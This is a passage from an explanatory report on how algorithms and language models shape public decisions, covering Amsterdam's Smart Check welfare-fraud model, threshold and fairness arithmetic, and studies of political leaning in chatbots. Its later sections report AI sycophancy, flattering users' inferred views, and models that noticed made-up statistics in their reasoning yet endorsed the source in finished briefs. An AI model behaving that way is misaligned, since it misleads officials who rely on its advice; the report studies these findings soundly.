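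Officials can resist an algorithm in ways that are harder to see than an open override. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where professionals resisted algorithmic tools. Where the tools were adopted, they tended to move discretion into less visible parts of the work. A caseworker who dislikes a risk score could similarly choose which details to enter into the system.

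Judges in general seem to disregard risk tools more than they obey them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. Even in Kentucky, judges required money bail in roughly half of low- and moderate-risk cases after the law recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Kentucky judges could have set money bail less often without greatly reducing the jail population, because some of the people they released without it would have paid and gone home anyway.

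### When officials defer

A heavy workload makes officials more likely to defer, but mainly when following the advice saves them work. The admissions officers were short of time because applications had risen and many applicants no longer sent test scores. They still had to read the files, because they could not tell from a score of 7 whom to admit. A busy caseworker, by contrast, saves time by letting a default investigation go ahead.

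Research on accountability and evidence from the courts seem to conflict on how exposure to blame affects officials. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and show less automation bias, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also finds that social accountability reduces this bias. Yet judges followed recommendations to detain more often when they were about to face voters.

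The difference probably lies in what people expect to answer for. A caseworker who must explain how she reached her decision has a reason to read the file. If she expects trouble only when a bad outcome becomes public, her safest choice is to follow the computer's recommendation, because she can cite it in her defence. No study here compares the two kinds of pressure directly, so this is a conjecture.

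The wording of advice also matters. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when a recommended action was added to the risk level they already had, and they treated nearly identical defendants differently when one was called "low" and the other "moderate". Showing uncertainty can help people decide when to rely on advice, as it did for the cadets, but members of the public largely disregarded the uncertainty they were shown. An agency therefore can't assume that displaying a low confidence level will make its staff discount a doubtful recommendation.

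Researchers know much less about the effect of seniority. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how responses to AI advice vary between judges. A senior official may find it easier to defend overriding the computer's advice, but may also have more to lose if the override goes wrong.

Both errors can occur in the same office. One caseworker may investigate an honest tenant because cancelling the investigation takes too long, while a colleague ignores a correct warning because she was embarrassed by an earlier one that was wrong. An agency that measures only how often its staff agree with the system will not find either problem, because staff who check carefully can have the same rate of agreement as staff who follow bad recommendations and ignore good ones.

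Ministers would probably face a different mix of these pressures. A chatbot's summary can save a minister a great deal of effort, but one she requested privately would give her almost no protection if the policy failed. Kentucky's recommendation could protect judges because the legislature backed it. An official adviser such as the Emirati Cabinet's could offer ministers similar protection, particularly if they had to explain any decision to reject its advice.

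## Where do value judgements enter a system that looks technical?

A caseworker who follows a computer's advice is also relying on choices made by the people who built the system. They had to decide what it should look for, which records it should learn from and how readily it should flag someone. Statistics can inform these decisions but cannot settle them alone.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, which would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand applicants' bank records or visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did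 investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The project is unusually well documented because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and internal documents, and the city ran the newsroom's tests on real cases.

The city had to make at least six choices, and each had a defensible alternative.

| Choice | What Amsterdam chose | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
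| Target variable | Applications that deserve investigation | Deliberate fraud only |
| Proxy for the target | Caseworkers' and investigators' past judgements | The amount of money wrongly paid |
| Data | 3,400 past investigations | A random sample of applications |
| Threshold | A score above 0.56 | Any other score |
| Fairness measure | Wrongly flag an equal share of each group | Make flags equally reliable for each group |
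| Display | A yes-or-no label | A probability |

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) summarises a list by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst of ways in which discrimination can enter such a system unintentionally. The list covers the target variable, the labels, the data and the characteristics the model uses. The last three choices in the table also matter, because they determine what an agency does with a prediction.

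### What should the model look for?

A model's target variable is the outcome engineers build it to predict. Amsterdam's target, "investigation-worthy" applications, covered much more than fraud, including serious paperwork mistakes. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates put actual fraud at around 3% of applications. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so two caseworkers could have labelled the same file differently.

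Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Such a system would also correct errors in who receives benefits, but it would target errors that harm poor residents.

American tax audits show how much an algorithm's target can matter. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it selects audits without knowing anyone's race. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the gap among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, to a policy decision to prioritise wrongly claimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. If the algorithm looked for total unreported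 tax instead, it would select fewer Black taxpayers and detect more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more because business accounts take longer to check than a claim about a dependent child. The tax authority therefore has to decide how much to spend on each audit and whose errors to pursue, and predicting wrongly claimed credits more accurately would not help it decide.

### When a proxy measures the wrong thing

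Even an agency that has settled on a target may be unable to measure it directly, and must then use a proxy. In the best-known example, American hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*). Illness is hard to reduce to one number, so the algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs instead.

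The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and the researchers calculated that without this gap they would have made up 46.5%.

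The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The cost model was somewhat better at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money could reasonably prefer it, but one that wants to help the sickest patients should not. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, the researchers combined predicted health and cost in one measure and reduced the bias by 84%.

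The 2019 study does not describe what hospitals use now, but its lesson applies to benefit claims. Suppose an agency's model uses "payments we later recovered" as a proxy for fraud. People with savings can repay quickly and people with lawyers can fight the demand, so the records may reflect who could pay or resist as well as who cheated. Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the problem.

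### Records made by earlier officials

Smart Check learned from past investigations of people whom caseworkers had already suspected. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with one group, the model could have learned to do the same. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes this happening at a British medical school in the 1980s. The school built a program to sort applicants based on its earlier admission decisions, and the program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

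Amsterdam left gender, nationality, age and postcodes out of the 15 characteristics its model used. This did not guarantee equal treatment, because other characteristics, such as the number of addresses on file, can be more common in some groups than others. Other governments were less careful. A model in Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on their mental health history, relationships and languages, according to Lighthouse Reports. In Denmark, the "Really Single" algorithm estimates whether a person who receives benefits for single people has a partner. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the algorithm takes "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns into account. A statistician can count how many households have three generations under one roof, but deciding that an uncommon household is a reason for suspicion is a value judgement.

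### Deriving the threshold

After a model estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent, someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the agency investigates. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to investigate an honest claim and how bad it would be to miss a fraudulent one.

Let p be the probability of fraud, C_FP the cost of investigating an innocent person (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative). If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake only if the claimant is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, it makes a mistake only if the claim is fraudulent, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is worthwhile when leaving the claim alone would cost at least as much:

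p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If an agency considers missing a fraud four times as bad as investigating an innocent person, it should investigate claimants whose probability of fraud is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If it considers investigating an innocent person four times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. When the model gives a claimant a 50% chance of fraud, the agency investigates under the first threshold but not the second, although the model is the same.

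The weights of the two officials who disagreed about the rent claim give thresholds of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%, and 5 / (5 + 10), or about 33%. The claim's 20% chance of being wrong fell between the two.

Experts do not agree on how much worse one error is than the other either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates for criminal risk scores that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Those figures imply thresholds from about 28% down to about 6%, so a person with a 15% risk could be classed as dangerous or safe depending on the estimate used.

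Agencies may also set a threshold without discussing how harmful each kind of error is, for example by investigating as many people as their staff can handle. Suppose an office has time for 500 investigations and the 500th riskiest claim has a 12% chance of being fraudulent. By investigating that claim, the office acts as if missing a fraud were at least seven times as bad as investigating an innocent person. If it hired more investigators and went further down the list, it would act as if missing a fraud were worse still by comparison, even if nobody in the office had changed their view of either error.

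Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 may protect applicants less than it appears to. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold treats a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed problem. But more than half of the cases in the training data carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. A model trained on such data will overestimate the probability that an ordinary applicant is investigation-worthy unless someone corrects it.

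A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the real odds of 7 to 93 gives about 0.1, or a probability of roughly 9%. A city that acts at 9% treats a missed problem as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The true figure may be quite different, because caseworkers had chosen which cases to investigate. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded from a live trial that the threshold was too low. The city may therefore have applied values it never intended.

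### Why fairness measures conflict

Besides deciding how many innocent people it will accept investigating, an agency has to decide how to distribute those mistakes between groups. Several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might differ only in how many are guilty. In each group, the system flags 60% of the guilty, and 60% of the people it flags are guilty. Innocent people are then more likely to be flagged in the group with more guilty people.

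| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people | 500 | 200 |
| Guilty people flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Innocent people flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable evidence in both groups, which seems fair. Yet an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in group B, which seems unfair. Chouldechova showed that this follows from an equation that holds for any such system:

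Share of innocent people flagged = g / (1 − g) × (1 − r) / r × c

Here g is the share of the group who are guilty, r is the share of flagged people who are guilty, and c is the share of guilty people whom the system flags. If r and c are the same for both groups but g is not, the result must differ. If the agency still required 60% of flagged people to be guilty but allowed only 10% of innocent people in group A to be investigated, it could flag only 125 people in that group, 75 of them guilty. It would then catch 15% of group A's guilty members, compared with 60% of group B's.

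Chouldechova wrote about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but the score could not meet both standards because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data they used reoffended.

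Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions. A given score must mean the same probability of guilt in each group, guilty people must have the same average score in each group, and so must innocent people. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal rates of guilt, and they can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of those cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the computer with human officials would not remove the conflict.

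Random checks can reduce the conflict if uneven past investigations have exaggerated the difference in guilt between groups. But where a real difference remains, someone has to choose between the standards. There is good reason for an official who acts on flags to want them equally reliable for every group, and for an innocent claimant to want to be no more likely to be flagged than any other innocent person.

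### Amsterdam's choice of fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Smart Check's first version, and they did not even agree on which nationality the model treated worse.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
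| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It thought the second gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. The choice was thoughtful, but someone who cared most about what happens to an innocent applicant could have argued for the fourth.

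The engineers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the gap on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked.

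In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. A higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. The official in charge of social affairs ended the trial that November.

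Careful engineers achieved equality on the measure they chose, but it did not last when the model moved from test data to real applicants. This was one trial in one city, so it does not show that a fair model is impossible, and the project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model.

### What the caseworker sees

The last choice is what to show on the screen. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, Smart Check labelled each application as worthy or not worthy of investigation. With a threshold of 0.56, applications scoring 0.57 and 0.95 would get the same label, while one scoring 0.55 would get the opposite label, much as with the Kentucky defendants on either side of a cutoff.

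If the agency shows caseworkers only a label, it sets one threshold for all of them. If it shows the probability, each caseworker can apply her own threshold, and one who worries about hardship may investigate only above 50% while her colleague starts at 20%. Showing a label treats claimants more consistently, while showing the probability leaves more room for facts that the model lacks. A caseworker may also approach a claimant differently if the screen shows "possible fraud" instead of "form may contain an error".

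Amsterdam kept people involved. One enforcement officer checked each flag, another investigated, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the label too much. But they could correct only individual mistakes, and it was not their job to reconsider the target or the fairness measure.

### Discount rates and the value of a life

Similar choices can decide the result when a government evaluates a whole policy. Cost-benefit analysis converts the effects of a policy into money and recommends it if the benefits exceed the costs. For a rule that prevents deaths, the analyst needs a value for each life saved and a discount rate, which is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay:

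Present value = future benefit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Economists usually derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $117 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $11.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly this value, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*.

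Suppose a clean-air rule would cost $500 million today and prevent 100 deaths twenty years from now, and nobody disputes either number. The table shows the present value of the benefit under two discount rates and two values of a life.

| Discount rate | $11.7 million per life | $6 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $787 million, so adopt the rule | $404 million, so reject it |
| 7% | $302 million, so reject it | $155 million, so reject it |

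Only one of the four combinations supports the rule. Economists can inform both inputs by studying what people pay for safety and what investments earn. But at a 7% discount rate, preventing one death today counts for as much as preventing nearly four deaths twenty years from now, and no study of investment returns can show that this is the right way to treat people in the future. Valuing a life raises a similar problem, because poor people can afford to pay less to avoid a risk, and a government has to decide whether their lives should count for less.

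In a January 2026 rule on power plant turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. ABC News (2026) reports that the agency will keep quantifying emissions until it is confident enough in its modelling to put a value on their effects again. In *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (The New York Times, 2026), an EPA spokeswoman says that "not monetizing does not equal not considering" people's health. But Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Planet Detroit that the change gives lives saved a value of zero, and called it "unprecedented".

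A total that leaves out the health benefits will favour weaker rules, because the costs to industry still appear in dollars. The EPA is right that officials can consider an effect without pricing it, and a single dollar figure can look more certain than it is. But uncertainty would be a better reason to publish a range than to leave the benefits out. Under President Biden, the agency estimated that each dollar spent on reducing fine particles could bring up to $77 in health benefits. Even if that estimate were far too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs.

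Some air pollution decisions do not depend on such totals. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* notes that the law requires the EPA to set national air quality standards on health grounds alone, without considering costs. Congress made the value judgement in that case.

### Are written values easier to contest?

Human discretion also involves values, and they are often harder to see. Before testing its model, Amsterdam measured its caseworkers for comparison and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city ended the trial, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

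They have a point, because a critic who reads that the threshold is 0.56 can argue for 0.7, and the city can change it for every applicant in an afternoon. A caseworker has no written threshold and might not be able to describe how she weighs an innocent applicant's distress against a missed fraud. Her colleague probably weighs them differently. The EPA dispute also arose because the agency publishes its analyses, which let critics see that it had left out a value it used to include.

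This advantage exists only if outsiders can see the choices and test their effects. Amsterdam allowed this, but many agencies do not check even their own systems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code for testing whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argues that the ruling confirms the importance of transparency but contains little about such systems in general.

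The written account also has to match what the system does. Amsterdam's register entry still says that Smart Check assesses applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the trial contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the trial. The entry would have misled anyone who relied on it, so outsiders need the results as well as the stated aims. A language model may not even have stated aims, because nobody has written down how it weighs one policy goal against another.

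Finally, critics need some power to change the choices. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. But when the council called in March 2022 for the project to end, the city carried on. Elected city councillors learned of the trial only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were "being informed" rather than asked. They could criticise the fairness measure, but by then the engineers had built the model around it.

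Before it builds the system, an agency that wants real debate could publish its choices in terms that people without statistical training can judge. A threshold of 0.2, for example, means that the agency will investigate four innocent people for every fraud it finds among the most doubtful cases it pursues. Publishing that ratio would help cheats much less than publishing the characteristics the model uses, and it would let a claimant or a member of parliament say that four is too many.

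## What values do language models bring to policy advice?

Amsterdam's engineers chose what Smart Check should look for, and critics could dispute their choice. When an official asks a general-purpose language model whether rent support should be more generous, any recommendation implies some weighting of tenants' security against taxpayers' money, but nobody, including the model's developer, chose that weighting. It comes from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, the developer's written rules and the wording of the official's question.

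### Text, ratings and rules

Developers usually train a language model in three stages, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) explain in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a guide for policymakers. The model first learns to predict words in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it on smaller datasets, for example to follow instructions, and finally adjust it to human preferences and safety requirements.

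What is missing from a model's training text will largely be missing from its answers. If the text contains thousands of articles on rents in Berlin and very few on rents in Lagos, a Nigerian official may get advice that suits Berlin. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the question shifted their stances more than any other method tried. The researchers took this as a sign that some leanings come from the training text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation. It found that training models to follow instructions reduced their bias towards politicians, countries and companies, but that the same patterns already existed in models without that training.

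Human ratings can add leanings of their own. Törnberg and Schimmel note in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training on their preferences may therefore produce a model that agrees with whoever is using it, which researchers call sycophancy. Ratings may also affect a model's answers on topics the raters never considered. If raters usually prefer the gentler of two replies to a tenant who is behind on rent, the model may come to favour tenants in housing policy too.

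Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. The 2024 version of OpenAI's published Model Spec, for example, asks models to "encourage fairness and kindness". *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on such a rule could explain why models argue for same-sex marriage, without anyone having told them to side with a party, though the paper cannot rule out other explanations. Almost everyone could accept the rule, but it does not settle what is fair in rent support, where a tenant, a landlord and a taxpayer may disagree. Outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it, which they cannot do with the preferences of thousands of anonymous raters. But they cannot tell from reading it how the model will apply it to a particular policy.

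### How researchers measure political leaning

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. All six models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on most questions, with the share ranging from 57% to 63% across models.

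The researchers then took the 500 questions that divide the parties most and added to the start of each one a sentence about who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the asker said | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% to 77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat…" | 85% to 93% |
| "As a conservative Republican…" | 14% to 43% |

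The models shifted much further for the Republican than for the Democrat, partly because they started so close to the Democratic end that they had little room to move further that way. Törnberg and Schimmel think there is another reason. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When she had said nothing about herself, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and usually described her as a researcher or pollster. The standard test may therefore partly measure how a model responds to someone it treats as a left-leaning academic. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's account of what an asker wants may not describe what produced its answer.

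Critics also doubt that questionnaires resemble ordinary use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots and found that people with political requests mostly wanted information or help with documents, and seldom stated an opinion. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research in which scores shifted substantially when the answer format changed. It also covers a study in which models' answers could look random after researchers corrected for a tendency to favour options in certain positions.

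Röttger and colleagues avoided these problems by having models write texts about political issues. They took 212 issues and thousands of requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations, and used a language model to classify each text as for, against or neutral. The eight models they tested in November 2024, including the one that classified the texts, had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, although on some issues that stance was neutral. For 20 issues, they compared the texts with the views of American voters on a polling website, and the models' texts were closer to Democrats' views on all but three. On the death penalty, the Democrats were almost evenly divided, while every model's texts leaned clearly against it. The voters were volunteers, so they may not represent their parties, and the models are now old.

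A third method is to ask readers. Stanford's business school describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This method measures how the answers seem to readers, who may disagree about where the centre is.

The three methods have different weaknesses but give similar results, so the leftward default is probably real, at least by American standards. Those standards do not suit every government. The death penalty is a partisan issue in the United States, but every country in the European Union has abolished it. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left–right scale is too simple, since a model can be progressive on culture and less so on economics. The lean also varies between models,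 and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

### When one word changes the answer

Officials seldom state their party in a prompt, but their wording may reveal it. For *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They put the questions to ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

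The models' answers moved towards the side whose term was used, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions. In seven models that anyone can download, changing the term reversed which side the answer favoured in 16.9% of pairs. The figure was 4.2% across three commercial models, but it varied greatly between them. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs when it had to choose from set answers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. A ministry can therefore reduce this problem by testing models before it picks one.

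Assumptions in the question had a larger effect. For example, when one version mentioned migrants' pressure on public services and the other their contribution to economic growth, the answers differed by an average of 1.14 points. This difference is harder to interpret, because a model may have accepted the stated assumption without changing its position on the policy. Even the loaded terms are not exact synonyms, since "illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" does not. But an official can't avoid the problem, because she has to use some term for the people.

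### AlgorithmWatch's tests

For an AlgorithmWatch report, Marsh tested prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, a policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing in Germany asks a chatbot to answer two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both offices want to be "evidence-based" and ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The chatbot told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation was better supported and Merz's office that the case against it was better supported, claiming medium confidence both times.

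Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed different views. Esken's office wrote that it favoured strong rules, Merz's that it worried about the burden on companies, and the prompt told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each. The politicians' names may have made no difference. The advice is still poor, because the evidence on regulation doesn't depend on who reads it, and a minister who received only one reply would not know about the other. Marsh adds that in some other cases a similar change had no such effect, or the chatbot pointed out that the question asked it to support a particular assumption.

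A second test gave the chatbot the same argument for nuclear power but changed its supposed author. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot called the foundation's support for nuclear power "highly implausible". Many people would conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

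These early tests, reported in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), were weak evidence. In the 26 trial runs, a model usually rated the same text under several names within one conversation, so each rating could have influenced the next. Loi then ran a larger study, registered in advance, with a separate request for each rating. Its clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy under the names of an anti-war group and a Republican student organisation.

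| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The model marked an argument down heavily when it came from a group that would not be expected to make it. A general preference for one group would have raised that group's scores on both arguments. This penalty was smaller or absent in some other models, including GPT-4o.

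Loi would still let models consider sources. A minister who can't check a claim herself has good reason to ask who made it and what they stand to gain. But he wants models to judge separately whether the source really said something, whether the source is credible, and whether the argument is sound. In the nuclear example, the chatbot let its doubts about whether the source had really made the argument affect its score for the argument's soundness.

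### Sycophancy and what people decide

A chatbot that goes along with its user could make her more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 American adults in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and said which way she was leaning. She chatted with an AI for a few minutes before making some of the decisions, but not the others.

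The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet the chats brought people who had started out leaning in opposite directions closer together. The gap between the two groups' average choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after an ordinary chat than with no chat. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. When the chatbot was told to be more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it still wasn't wider than with no chat.

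Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. In decisions with a correct answer, people who had chatted with it were more accurate. This is good evidence against the simplest fear about sycophancy. But the participants were not officials, and only a few of the decisions resembled public policy, such as how far to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

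On such a question, moving closer together isn't necessarily an improvement. Two ministers who disagree about inflation might converge because the chatbot told each of them a fact she had overlooked, which would clearly be good. They might also converge because it gave them both the same view of how bad inflation is, which is not clearly good. We can't tell which happened just from seeing that they disagree less.

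### The small choices in a policy brief

An official who asks a chatbot a question can at least see how she worded it, but an agent that drafts a whole brief makes many choices she never sees. If asked for a paper on rent support, it might search for "housing insecurity" or "benefit dependency", open twelve of the two hundred reports it finds, compare the country with Denmark or with Texas, and put one option first. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, call these choices about what to include and how to present it "discretionary micro-decisions".

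Ten such choices with two reasonable options each would allow 2^10 = 1,024 different briefs, and the official reads one. Even if she checked every sentence and found it true, she would not learn that an equally accurate brief could have made the opposite recommendation look natural. Civil servants make the same choices, but a minister can ask a colleague why she left out Texas, and gets to know her leanings over the years.

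The agent may also judge its sources badly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected made-up statistics shown on their own, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model noted the problem in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. Together with the lack of caution about causes that Okumura found, these results suggest that models asked for a finished brief can leave out doubts they would raise if asked directly.

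A ministry would struggle to look up how well an agent makes these choices. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on standard tests for agents and found no test that met all their criteria for public-sector use, which include realistic government tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

### What would a neutral model do?

Some governments have responded by demanding neutrality. In July 2025 the United States issued an order on the AI that federal agencies buy, part of the Trump administration's effort to make AI "free from ideological bias". *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, objected that the effort had so far given no guidance on how to define or measure such bias or avoid government censorship.

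Reasonable definitions of neutrality conflict, as the fairness measures did in Amsterdam. A model could take the midpoint between the main parties, but that differs from country to country and shifts whenever a party changes position. It could give each side equal space, which would be fair on abortion but would misrepresent the evidence on whether vaccines cause autism. It could give every user the same answer, though that answer might be slanted. Or it could decline to take sides, but then it could only compare the costs of two rent schemes, not recommend one.

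A government that buys AI also has an interest in what counts as neutral. A company that wants federal contracts has good reason to adopt the current administration's idea of neutrality, which the next administration may consider biased. Without a rule, however, the decision falls to company executives, whom no voter chose. The essay suggests that competition might help if companies offered models with different, well-informed views. That had not happened by late 2024, when Röttger and colleagues found models from four developers strikingly similar. Grok's more conservative answers show, though, that a developer can produce a model that differs from the others.

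For policy advice, it seems best to divide the job between the minister and the developer. The minister could set the weights, as she might when choosing between rent schemes, and publish them so that parliament can question her choices. The developer would be responsible for how the model handles evidence, including whether it applies the same standard to studies on both sides. Loi also prefers rules about procedure to rules about which conclusions are correct, because he doubts that anyone is in a privileged position to certify good reasoning.

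This division would not remove the developer's influence. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write in favour of each of 212 issues, it did so consistently for 167, and it was hardest to steer on issues where its default stance was strongest. A minister could also adjust her weights until she got the recommendation she wanted. Setting the weights before seeing the results would help, as would letting her opponents run the same question with their own weights.

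### Many governments, a few models

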